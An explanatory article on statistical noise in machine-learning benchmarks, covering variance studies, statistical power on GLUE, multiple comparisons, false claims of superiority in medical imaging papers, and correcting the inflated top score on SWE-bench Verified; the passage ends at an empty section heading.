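Real development falls between the ordinary searches and the attack. Developers rarely submit thousands of random routers, but they do study results task by task, and AI agents make it easy to try hundreds of variants. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this leads to false progress. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided the development of later models, then check whether the gains hold up on fresh samples of the same tasks.

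## Published improvements compared with measured noise

A record can be false even if nobody has overfitted the test set, because its lead may be smaller than the noise. Comparing published gains with the benchmark's noise can show how common such leads are.

### Successive records on CIFAR-10 and SST-2

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much a method's score changes when researchers repeat the whole process of building and testing a model. They used five tasks, including CIFAR-10 and SST-2 (classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative), and varied one thing at a time. They repeatedly drew new training and test sets from the available examples. To vary the random choices made during training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples, they trained 200 times with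 different random numbers. They also repeated the search for good settings 20 times with each of three search methods.

The choice of data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the search for settings caused about as much as the starting weights. On the three classification tasks, the variation from the data was close to what the standard error formula predicts from the size of the test set.

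Bouthillier and colleagues then plotted successive published records against this noise and marked each one as significant or not. They did not state what share passed, but they estimated that the average published improvement was about 2.0σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one method's score over full repetitions. If researchers run each method once, the difference between two scores has to exceed

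1.645 · √(σ² + σ²) ≈ 2.3σ

to be significant in a one-sided 5% test. The average improvement therefore fell slightly short. Under a flat prior, an improvement of 2.0σ comes from a method that is no better than the old one about 8% of the time, and smaller improvements are more doubtful.

This test is stricter than the definition of a false record requires. It checks whether the new method would win again after retraining on new data, but a record belongs to one trained model. It also treats the two scores as independent, so it lacks the added precision of a paired comparison.

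Many researchers try to deal with noise by averaging several runs with different starting weights. This helps less than one might expect, because runs that share a data split and settings also share whatever luck came with them. If V is the variance of a single run's score and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has variance

V · (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k)

As the number of runs k grows, the variance of their average approaches ρV instead of zero, where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of runs is no more precise than averaging two independent ones. In the experiments, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was at best about as precise as averaging two complete repetitions. Also varying the data split and the other random choices made the average more precise,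 and took about a fiftieth of the computation needed to repeat everything, including the search for settings.

Bouthillier and colleagues also simulated how often different rules lead to a wrong conclusion. One common rule is to accept a new method if it beats the old one in a single run by a typical published margin, which they set at 2.0σ. This rule accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were clearly better, meaning that they would beat the old method in at least three-quarters of repeated runs. Averaging 50 runs with the same margin reduced false alarms to below 5% but missed about 90% of the better methods, because the margin was now much larger than the remaining noise. Their own rule, based on how often the new method wins over many runs, had about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of the better methods, but it requires around 29 trainings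 of each method.

### What the GLUE tests could detect

Someone choosing between two finished models doesn't need to know how they would score after retraining. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied comparisons between finished models on GLUE, a suite of language tests that includes SST-2. They labelled 119 accuracy comparisons and 57 claims of improvement in 14 papers whose models had matched or beaten BERT, an influential 2018 language model, on the GLUE leaderboard. They counted a result as a claim of improvement if the paper printed its new score in bold and called it state-of-the-art.

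Their main concern was statistical power, the probability that a test gives a significant result when one model really is better by a given amount. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If two models disagree on a share d of n items, 80% power requires a true gain of about

2.8 · √(d/n)

The true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors above the 1.96 needed for significance if the observed gain is to fall short only one time in five. Card and colleagues estimated d, the share of items on which two models disagree, from the answers of ten strong models. More accurate models agreed more often. On MRPC, where the best model scored 92%, their formula gives a d of about 6%.

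| Test | Items | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI, first test set | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| MNLI, second test set | 9,847 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the average claimed gain was well below the smallest gain the test could reliably detect. The averages also include large early jumps such as BERT's, and gains tend to shrink as scores rise. On every test except QNLI, the gain that Card and colleagues predicted for the next record was too small to detect reliably.

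Most of the 14 papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated what such tests would have shown. About 51% of the 57 claims would have been significant, and only 46% came from comparisons with adequate power. They also compared the claimed gains with the smallest detectable ones, and about 37% were large enough. That share depends on how often the models are assumed to have agreed, and it rises to 78% under the most generous assumption.

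Under a flat prior, even a non-significant gain is more likely to be real than not, so this doesn't mean that half of the claims were false. Researchers have estimated the chance of a false claim more directly for medical imaging papers.

Low power also inflates the gains that do reach significance. Card and colleagues consider a 500-item test on which two models disagree 10% of the time and the new model is truly better by 2 points. The test has only about 25% power. Significant results show an average gain of nearly 4 points, because a true 2-point gain reaches significance only when the sample happens to favour the new model. With 2,000 items, power is close to 80% and significant results overstate the gain by only about 10%. The 500-item case matches the more favourable assumption about SWE-bench Verified, where 80% power would require a true lead of about 4 points. Publishing only significant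 records would therefore reduce the number of false records but leave many of the reported leads too large.

Card and colleagues also examined failed attempts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with 8,862 items. Using results for 144 models, they compared each new submission with the best earlier one. Only 19 of 143 submissions improved enough on the separate validation data to have 80% power on the test, and 14 of these were then significantly better on the test. That is about what 80% power predicts, so the other five may still have been real improvements. Of the remaining 124 submissions, only three were significantly better than the previous best, and newer submissions beat all three within five days. The great majority were significantly worse than the previous best. Most new attempts on this leaderboard were failures, which supports a more sceptical prior than the flat one for a submission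 about which nothing else is known.

### How often a significant result repeats

Researchers usually express significance as a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, Berrar (2024) asked how likely a significant result is to be significant again, in the same direction, when someone repeats the experiment on new data from the same population.

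In Berrar's simplest example, model A beats model B on 29 of 44 datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.0488. If A's true chance of winning on a dataset is the observed 29/44, or 66%, it has about a 57% chance of winning at least 29 times in a repeat. That chance is close to 50% because the repeat has to reach the threshold the first experiment barely reached. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a replication chance of about 75%. For a chance of around 95%, he recommends a threshold of 0.003 or lower. On 500 tasks where the models disagree on 10%, meeting that threshold would require a lead of about 4.2 points, or 21 tasks.

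These estimates are very uncertain. For the 29 wins, the true chance of winning could plausibly be from 50% to 80%, which puts the replication chance between 2.5% and 99%. The estimates also assume that the observed effect equals the true one, which is too optimistic for a result that became known because it was significant, as Card and colleagues' example shows.

A record can be real even if a replication fails. Under a flat prior, a lead with a p-value of 0.05 (1.96 standard errors) has only a 2.5% chance of being false, meaning that the leading model is not truly better. But the lead has only about a 50% chance of being significant again in a repeat of the test, because a truly better model can easily show a smaller lead the second time.

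### Testing many pairs of models

A leaderboard with nine models has 36 pairs, and testing each pair separately at the 5% level can produce false claims of a difference even if all the models are equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests was significant in 19% of the simulations. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It reduced that rate to 4%.

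He then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction for multiple comparisons, and three were significant afterwards. Neighbours in the ranking were at most 1.7 points apart, with a paired standard error of about 1.3, so none of these gaps was significant even before correction. One of the three differences that remained significant after correction would not have been significant under another reasonable statistical model, which gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

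Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how many gaps in a ranking remain significant after correction. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the 2024 scores of nine models on MMLU, an older exam benchmark with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o at the top. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 bookkeeping tasks and found that 34 of the 36 pairwise gaps were significant.

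The two studies' results are closer than they sound, because one emphasises gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking and the other counts all pairs. The gap was significant for 33 of the 36 pairs on MMLU and 34 of the 36 on APEX-Accounting. Among neighbours, three of the eight gaps on MMLU and two of the eight on APEX-Accounting were not significant. Most pairs are easy to separate because the models are several places apart, so a count of all pairs is little help in judging records, which usually involve close rivals.

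Some of the remaining difference comes from the corrections. Chandrahas used Holm's method, which limits the chance of even one false claim to 5%. It compares the smallest of the 36 p-values with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff. When only the three narrowest MMLU gaps were left, the smallest p-value was about 0.02, slightly above the cutoff of 0.05/3, or 0.017.

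Benchek and colleagues used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false claims among the significant results. It compares the k-th smallest of 36 p-values with 0.05k/36, so all 36 pass if the largest is at most 0.05. The three narrow MMLU gaps have individual p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03, so every gap on MMLU would have been significant with this method.

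Chandrahas also had only the models' total scores, so he could not compare the models question by question. He points out that a paired test would probably find more of the gaps significant. By Wang's rule of thumb, the paired standard errors would be between 0.25 and 0.4 points. All three gaps would then exceed three standard errors, so even a one-point lead can be well established on a test of this size.

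APEX-Accounting has far fewer tasks but could still separate most of its models. Its graders give partial credit on an average of about 14 criteria per task, and each score averages three runs, which reduces the noise. The models also differ more, with scores from 24.4% to 56.4%, or about 4 points between neighbours on average. The statistical tests may somewhat overstate how certain the gaps are, because the tasks in each group of 16 use the same fictional company's records and so are not independent.

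Neither correction is quite right for a record. A new model is mainly compared with the current leader, so correcting for all 36 pairs is too strict if the developer made only one attempt. If the developer tested 20 versions and announced the best, the correction should cover all 20 attempts, but outsiders may not know about them.

### Three checks on ten leaderboards

A statistically significant lead can still depend on how the benchmark counts success. On APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the grading criteria and Muse Spark 1.1 met 52.6%. But over eight attempts per task, Muse Spark fully solved 18 tasks that Claude never did, while Claude fully solved 16 that Muse Spark never did.

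Oh's three checks can reveal similar weaknesses. For each pair of models on his ten leaderboards, he took the one with the better average over all tasks as the winner and calculated three measures:

- Effect size is the winner's average lead divided by the standard deviation of its lead from task to task. The pair fails at 0.2 or less.
- Win rate is the share of tasks on which the winner is ahead. The pair fails at 60% or less.
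- Breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would wipe out or reverse the lead. The pair fails at 20% or less.

He applied these to all pairs among the top 20 models, or among 14 models for time-series forecasting. In total, 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%) failed at least one check. The table also gives the share of pairs that differed significantly in a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences on individual tasks by size to see whether they favour one model.

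| Leaderboard | Tasks | Pairs failing at least one check | Pairs differing significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 39% | 75% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 42% | 64% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 44% | 49% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 46% | 9% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 54% | 36% |
| TabArena (tables, numerical predictions) | 13 | 58% | 38% |
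| TabArena (tables, several classes) | 8 | 59% | 7% |
| TabArena (tables, two classes) | 30 | 61% | 44% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, absolute error) | 72 | 62% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench (forecasting, squared error) | 72 | 75% | 65% |

A pair can fail these tests even when the winner truly has the better average, so the failure rates are not rates of false records. Suppose a model leads by 12 points on two of ten tasks and trails by one point on the other eight. Its average lead is 1.6 points, and if each task had a million questions, the noise would be negligible and the record would be true. The pair would still fail on win rate, because the model wins only 20% of the tasks, and on breakdown point, because removing the two tasks it wins reverses the order.

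In the table, 75% of pairs on HELM MMLU differed significantly but only 61% passed all three checks, so at least 14% of pairs differed significantly and still failed at least one check. For forecasting with squared error, at least 40% of pairs did. The same forecasting models on the same datasets failed less often when the leaderboard used absolute errors, because squaring lets one dataset with very large errors dominate the average.

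Passing the checks doesn't rule out noise. On TabArena's multiclass leaderboard, 41% of pairs passed all three checks, but only 7% differed significantly. With eight datasets, an effect size of 0.2 is a lead of less than 0.6 standard errors, so a lead can pass the effect-size check even when the choice of datasets could easily explain it.

Failures were most common near the top. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top ten models failed at least one check, compared with 39% among the top 20 and 20% among the top 60. The top two models were 0.07 points apart. Oh did not look at successive record holders, but pairs among the top ten are probably a better guide to them than the wider comparisons.

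Adding tasks did not reduce the failures. When Oh used only seven of the 57 MMLU subjects, 30% of pairs among the top 20 failed, a smaller share than with all 57. He attributes the failures to differences between subjects, not to having too few subjects. But effect size and win rate would not necessarily improve with more subjects even if the variation between subjects were only noise from the limited number of questions in each. Distinguishing real differences from this noise would take more questions per subject, or repeated samples of questions from the same subjects.

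## Medical imaging papers: the chance that a claimed winner is not better

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that the winning method in a medical imaging paper was no better than its closest rival, for every paper in the sample that gave enough information.

They looked at two kinds of task. In classification, a model sorts images into categories, such as scans with and without a tumour, and is usually scored on accuracy. In segmentation, a model marks which pixels of an image belong to an organ or a tumour. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the model's region and the correct one, divided by the sum of their sizes. A perfect match scores 100%.

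### What the papers claimed

The papers came from MICCAI 2023, a medical imaging conference that accepted 730 of more than 2,300 submissions. Christodoulou and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts for "classification" or "segmentation" and dropped 38 papers that were mainly about something else. That left 347 papers, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. Two researchers independently read each paper and recorded its claims, scores and data splits, and two others helped settle disagreements.

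Over 80% of the papers claimed that a new method outperformed other methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a significance test. The median lead over the second-best method was one point for both kinds of task. Among papers with a separate test set, the median test set size was 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation, and a quarter of the segmentation test sets had 25 images or fewer.

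Confidence intervals were even rarer than significance tests. An earlier paper by the same group, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), found that only one of the 221 segmentation papers gave any. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration requires them when a company submits an AI-based medical device for approval, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026).

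Even papers that report a significance test may have used an invalid one. Many biomedical researchers use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, ten parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The ten results are not independent, because the training sets overlap. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, checked 210 studies from high-impact journals that compared models this way and found that 204 used tests that assume independence. In simulations with equally good models, the two most common of these tests gave a significant result about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When the researchers repeated the cross-validation 30 times, the rate rose to 77%. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded papers that used only cross-validation from their probability estimates,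 so this problem doesn't affect the results below.

### From a reported lead to a probability

The estimate requires scores for at least two methods and a separate test set of known size. Only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers met these conditions, so the study's best-known percentages describe 174 of the 347 papers.

Take a typical classification paper, in which the winner scores 80% and the runner-up 79% on 500 images. The calculation goes as follows.

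1. Assume that both methods were right on 67% of the images. Papers rarely report this figure, so Christodoulou and colleagues borrowed the median from five model designs that they had run on 12 other medical tasks.
2. Work out the disagreements. Only the winner was right on 13% of the images, or 65, and only the runner-up was right on 12%, or 60.
3. Start from a flat prior, which treats every combination of probabilities for the four possible outcomes (both right, only the winner, only the runner-up, neither) as equally plausible.
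4. Update the prior with the counts, draw many plausible combinations at random, and count how often the runner-up is at least as good as the winner.

In this example, the runner-up is at least as good about 33% of the time.

In segmentation, every image has its own Dice score. The standard error of the lead is

√((s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁s₂)/n)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across images, r is the correlation between those scores, and n is the number of images. Christodoulou and colleagues took r from an earlier contest with 19 methods and ten tasks. The median was 0.67, which happens to match the classification figure but measures something different. Few papers reported usable standard deviations, so the group estimated them from the average Dice score, using a curve from its 2024 paper. At an average of 80%, the curve gives a standard deviation of about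 15 points. A lead of 80% to 79% on 62 images then has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the chance that it is false is about 27%.

The segmentation example has an eighth as many images as the classification example but a slightly lower chance of a false claim. When two classifiers disagree on an image, one scores 100 points and the other scores 0, so the difference between them in the example has a standard deviation of 50 points per image. For segmentation, the standard deviation is about 13 points, because both methods usually find most of the organ. The number of images needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so segmentation needs only about a fifteenth as many.

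Christodoulou and colleagues attribute the difference to every pixel carrying information about performance. The extra pixels do help, but neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so a scan with a million pixels gives far less information than a million separate tests. They estimate that for a one-point lead, bringing the chance of a false claim below 5% requires at least 4,000 test images for classification, eight times the median, and 620 for segmentation, about ten times the median.

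### How many of the claims are probably false

The last row of the table is not in the paper. It follows from the two rows above it.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the calculation | 43 | 131 |
| Papers with a chance of a false claim above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with a chance of a false claim above 30% | 58% | 25% |
| Expected share of false claims | 19–38% | 9–23% |

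It is easy to misread the 86% as the share of claims that are false. It is the share that would fail a conventional one-sided significance test, and many of those claims are probably true. The expected share of false claims is the average of the individual probabilities, which Christodoulou and colleagues do not report. But their thresholds set limits on it. Under a flat prior no probability can exceed 50%, since a method that came out ahead is more likely than not to be better. For classification, 58% of papers therefore lie between 30% and 50%, 28% lie between 5% and 30%, and the other 14% lie between zero and 5%. Putting every paper at the bottom of its range gives the lower limit, and putting every paper at the top gives the upper one:

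0.58 × 30% + 0.28 × 5% + 0.14 × 0% ≈ 19%

0.58 × 50% + 0.28 × 30% + 0.14 × 5% ≈ 38%

On the study's assumptions, the claimed winner was not better than the runner-up in an estimated 8 to 16 of the 43 classification papers and 12 to 30 of the 131 segmentation papers. Even the upper limits imply that most of the claimed winners were better.

### The borrowed agreement values

The classification estimates depend on the assumption that both methods were right on 67% of the images, a figure that does not transfer well between papers. For example, two methods that each score 95% must both be right on at least 90% of the images. Where 67% was impossible, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value. For accurate methods, this means assuming that the two never fail on the same image, which is the largest disagreement their scores allow.

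Suppose two methods score 90% and 89% on 500 images. The rule then implies that they disagree on 21% of the images, more than the 19% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, so they probably disagree less often. The chance of a false claim is about 31% with 21% disagreement, 24% with 10%, and 16% with 5%. For weak methods, the rule understates this chance. At 60% and 59%, it implies that the winner was right on every image the runner-up got right, which lowers the chance to under 2%.

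Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with agreement values of 47% and 83% and reached the same conclusions. But if the two methods' accuracies average more than 91.5%, all three values are impossibly low and the rule replaces them with the same number, so this check cannot reveal a problem in those papers. The 86% figure is still fairly reliable. A one-point lead on 500 images stays above the 5% threshold unless the methods disagree on less than about 2% of the images. The 58% figure is less reliable, because more realistic agreement could move many papers from just above 30% to just below it.

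The segmentation estimates seem more robust. In the 62-image example, the chance of a false claim ranges from 20% at a correlation of 0.82 to 32% at a correlation of 0.44, the upper and lower quartiles in the earlier contest. The true correlations may often be near 0.82 or higher, since many new methods are modified versions of the ones they compete with. The formula itself may also be somewhat off at 62 images, because André and colleagues found that confidence intervals need from a few dozen to several thousand cases to be reliable, depending on the task and the measure.

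The formula also covers only one test set at a time, but a paper may report several. If a method leads by one point on each of three test sets like the one in the example, and its true lead is the same on all three, the chance that it is no better falls from 27% to about 14%. The lower figure holds only if the researchers did not pick the three from a longer list.

### The flat prior

The 50% cap depends on the prior, although Christodoulou and colleagues and *How does it work?*, a guide to the method from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), present it as true by definition. If new segmentation methods in some field are on average one point worse than the best existing one, with a standard deviation of one point, then a method that leads by one point in the 62-image example has about a 70% chance of being no better. The chance falls to about 12% if new methods are instead one point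 better on average.

So the chance that a claimed winner is not better could be higher than the upper limits of 38% and 23%. That depends on how often new methods in medical imaging really improve on old ones, and the evidence on segmentation suggests that they often don't.

### Beating a weak runner-up

The calculation compares each winner with the runner-up in the same paper, not with the best method in the field. The researchers choose the rivals and usually train them too. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Touchstone Benchmark*, complain that researchers put more effort into tuning their own method than the alternatives. A larger test set doesn't correct for this, because it only measures a badly tuned rival's disadvantage more precisely.

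Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, retrained recent segmentation methods on six datasets under the same conditions. Their baseline was nnU-Net, a 2018 program that automatically adapts a standard neural network to each new dataset. Most of the newer methods did not beat it. On a dataset of kidney tumours, nnU-Net scored 86.0%, while three methods based on transformers, a newer network design, scored 84.6%, 81.3% and 75.9%. U-Mamba did about as well as nnU-Net, but one version scored within a quarter of a point of the same network without the Mamba layers, its claimed innovation.

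Some progress was real. A method called MedNeXt beat the original nnU-Net on all six datasets, by up to 2.3 points, though it took many times longer to train. Isensee and colleagues maintain nnU-Net, so a sceptic could object that they knew how to get the best results from it but not from the other programs.

Bassi and colleagues avoided that objection. They invited the inventors of 19 algorithms to train their own methods on the same 5,195 CT scans, then tested the methods on 5,903 scans the inventors did not know would be used. Two methods led on one test set and two on the other, and none of the differences among these winners was significant. Three of the four were built on nnU-Net. Because the inventors did their own tuning and the test was nearly a hundred times the usual size, this tie makes it hard to believe that most one-point leads in ordinary papers show a new best method.

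### Selective reporting

The calculation also doesn't account for the winner's curse, which arises when researchers try several versions of a method on the test set and publish the best one. It leaves out leaks of test data into training and the tendency to publish only successes too, though Christodoulou and colleagues mention all three problems. The runner-up's score is probably a little inflated by luck as well, because it is the best of several rivals, but this effect is smaller and works in the opposite direction.

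Isensee and colleagues describe other choices that can favour a new method. Some papers report results for only some of the organs in a dataset, without explanation. Others draw half or more of their evidence from datasets poorly suited to comparing methods. One such dataset, BTCV, has 30 scans, and the noise in a method's score on it was larger than the typical difference between methods.

Selective reporting and weak runners-up both make the expected shares of 19–38% and 9–23% too low as estimates of how many papers wrongly claimed a new state of the art. The agreement rule probably makes the classification range too high for accurate methods, but nobody has measured how much these errors offset each other.

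### If the models were trained again

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, broadly reproduced the estimates and then added the variation from retraining a model with different random numbers. Based on earlier studies, they assumed this variation was typically one point per method. This adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the squared standard error in the segmentation formula, so the standard error can never fall below about 1.4 points. A one-point lead would therefore have at least a 24% chance of being false, however many images the test contained. They concluded that researchers need leads of more than three points to be confident.

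Like Bouthillier and colleagues' test, this test checks whether the method would win again after retraining, not whether the finished model is better. The one-point figure is uncertain because it came from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, where the variation ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. Sanchez and colleagues expect the variation to be smaller on large test sets.

The original study has begun to influence practice. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a paper on detecting leukaemia, cites such findings as its reason for including significance tests. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) has also put the calculation online as *Claims Reloaded*. Reviewers can enter a paper's scores and test-set size, and researchers can upload their models' scores on every test case, which avoids having to guess how often the models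 agree.

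## SWE-bench Verified: thirteen records in one year

The estimates for medical imaging depend on guesses about how often two methods agree, because few papers publish results image by image. SWE-bench Verified's maintainers publish which of the 500 tasks each entry solved, so anyone can compare two entries task by task without guessing how often they agree.

Two sets of hidden tests check a model's fix for each task. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set already pass and should keep passing, to catch fixes that break something else. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had 2,294 tasks, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

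An entry on the official leaderboard combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that lets the model search files, edit code and run programs. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries up to September 18, 2025, 74 of them from companies.

### The records of 2025

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists the dates and official scores of 107 entries. Sorted by date, the entries show thirteen successive top scores for 2025.

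| Date | Entry | Score | Lead over the previous record (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Blackbox AI Agent | 62.8% | 0.8 or less |
| January 17 | W&B Programmer | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| March 16 | Augment Agent | 65.4% | 0.8 |
| April 15 | OpenHands | 65.8% | 0.4 |
| April 30 | Zencoder | 70.0% | 4.2 |
| May 15 | Refact Agent | 70.4% | 0.4 |
| May 19 | Trae | 70.6% | 0.2 |
| May 22 | Claude 4 Opus with tools | 73.2% | 2.6 |
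| June 3 | Refact Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 1.2 |
| June 12 | Trae | 75.2% | 0.8 |
| August 4 | EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 1.6 |
| September 28 | Trae with Doubao Seed Code | 78.8% | 2.0 |
| December 5 | Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 0.4 |

The list lacks the entry that led at the end of 2024, so the size of the first rise has to come from another source. Xu and colleagues also counted 13 rises, with a median of 0.8 points, and found that 7 were smaller than 0.9 points. Those figures match the table only if the first rise was 0.8 points or less.

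Chance cannot explain the climb as a whole. Martinez and Franch report 41 entries on the leaderboard in mid-November 2024. By the 1/n law, growing from 41 to 133 equally good entries would produce about 1.2 records on average, but the table shows eleven between January and mid-September. Unreported failures would not explain the difference either, because developers would have had to make about 60,000 times as many attempts as before for chance to produce eleven records.

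Some of the steps were very small, though. *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified* (Gao and Tian, 2025) announced a score of 70.6% for ByteDance's coding agent and called it "a significant achievement". The agent had solved 353 tasks, one more than Refact's agent had solved four days earlier. Trae's record lasted three days.

### Correcting the top score by resampling

Xu and colleagues estimated how much of the top score was due to luck. Their February 2026 snapshot has 173 entries, two of them tied for first at 79.2%.

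1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all 173 entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on the full 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500) ≈ 0.73, because a score on 500 tasks is less noisy than one on 268.

The method treats each entry's score on all 500 tasks as its true score. Each resample's winner owes its place partly to a lucky draw of tasks, and the gap between its resample score and its full score shows how much the draw helped. The method keeps all the entries' results on a task together, which accounts for their tendency to fail on the same tasks.

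Drawing 500 tasks each time would treat every gap on the real leaderboard as a true difference in ability, including gaps that arose by chance. Drawing fewer tasks increases the noise relative to those gaps, so nearly equal entries trade places, as they should. But it also makes real differences harder to detect. In a simulation with two models whose true averages were 10 points apart, the method subtracted about 0.18 points from the winner's score when the real inflation was less than 0.01.

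The correction for first place was 1.12 points. Because two entries tied for the top score, Xu and colleagues averaged the corrections for first and second place and subtracted that average of 0.90 points from both scores, which left each at 78.3%. The two leaders each came first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-place entry came first in 26%.

They also put 13 entries in an unresolved top group. For each entry they found the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its resampled results, and all 13 ranges include sixth place. The group grows to 29 entries with 99% ranges. It shrinks to four if tasks from the same software project are allowed to become easier or harder together, but this hardly changes the correction. The correction is more sensitive to the size of the draw, and rises to 1.91 points with draws of only 12 tasks.

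To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. They did this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks. On average, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18, but the correction was too large for second place, where the score went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 too low.

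Simulations based on SWE-bench Verified gave a similar result. The winner's average inflation fell from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical (root-mean-square) error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The method can therefore remove most of the average inflation, but it can't be used to tell how lucky a particular leader was.

The 14 benchmarks show what makes the inflation large or small. The table gives eight of them.

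| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction (points) | Models in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 0.87 | 4 |
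| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 0.53 | 3 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

Both benchmarks with 50 tasks have corrections of more than 3 points, even though one compares 81 models and the other only seven. Tau2 Telecom is also small, but its leader is so far ahead that luck matters little. WildBench has the most tasks and grades each answer from 1 to 10, so one answer changes the score less than it would with pass/fail grading. The correction exceeds one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and only two of the 14 have a clear leader.

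Adding tasks would reduce the inflation only slowly. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to lower the expected inflation to half a point, and about 10,000 to lower it to a quarter of a point.

### Why "7 of 13" is not a count of false records

Seven of the 13 rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points, but they can still be real improvements because the old leader's score was inflated too. Suppose the old leader scored 75.0%, including 0.9 points of luck, and a newcomer scored 75.4% with no luck. The record rose by only 0.4 points, but the newcomer is better by 1.3 points.

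Both models also attempted the same 500 tasks, so the noise in the lead depends on how many of those tasks only one of them solved. Records with leads just below and just above 0.9 points are therefore about equally likely to be false. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if the lead exceeds the inflation, but under a flat prior, even a record with a lead of exactly 0.9 points would be false more than a quarter of the time.

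The 0.9-point threshold also comes from a single snapshot taken after the year ended, and the leader had far fewer rivals early in 2025. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) counted 99 entries in mid-July, more than twice as many as in the previous November, and the gaps between the top entries changed as well. Even within the single snapshot, the threshold depends on the size of the draw. The smallest draws give 1.91 points, and 10 of the 13 rises would fall below that.

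### How many of the thirteen were probably false

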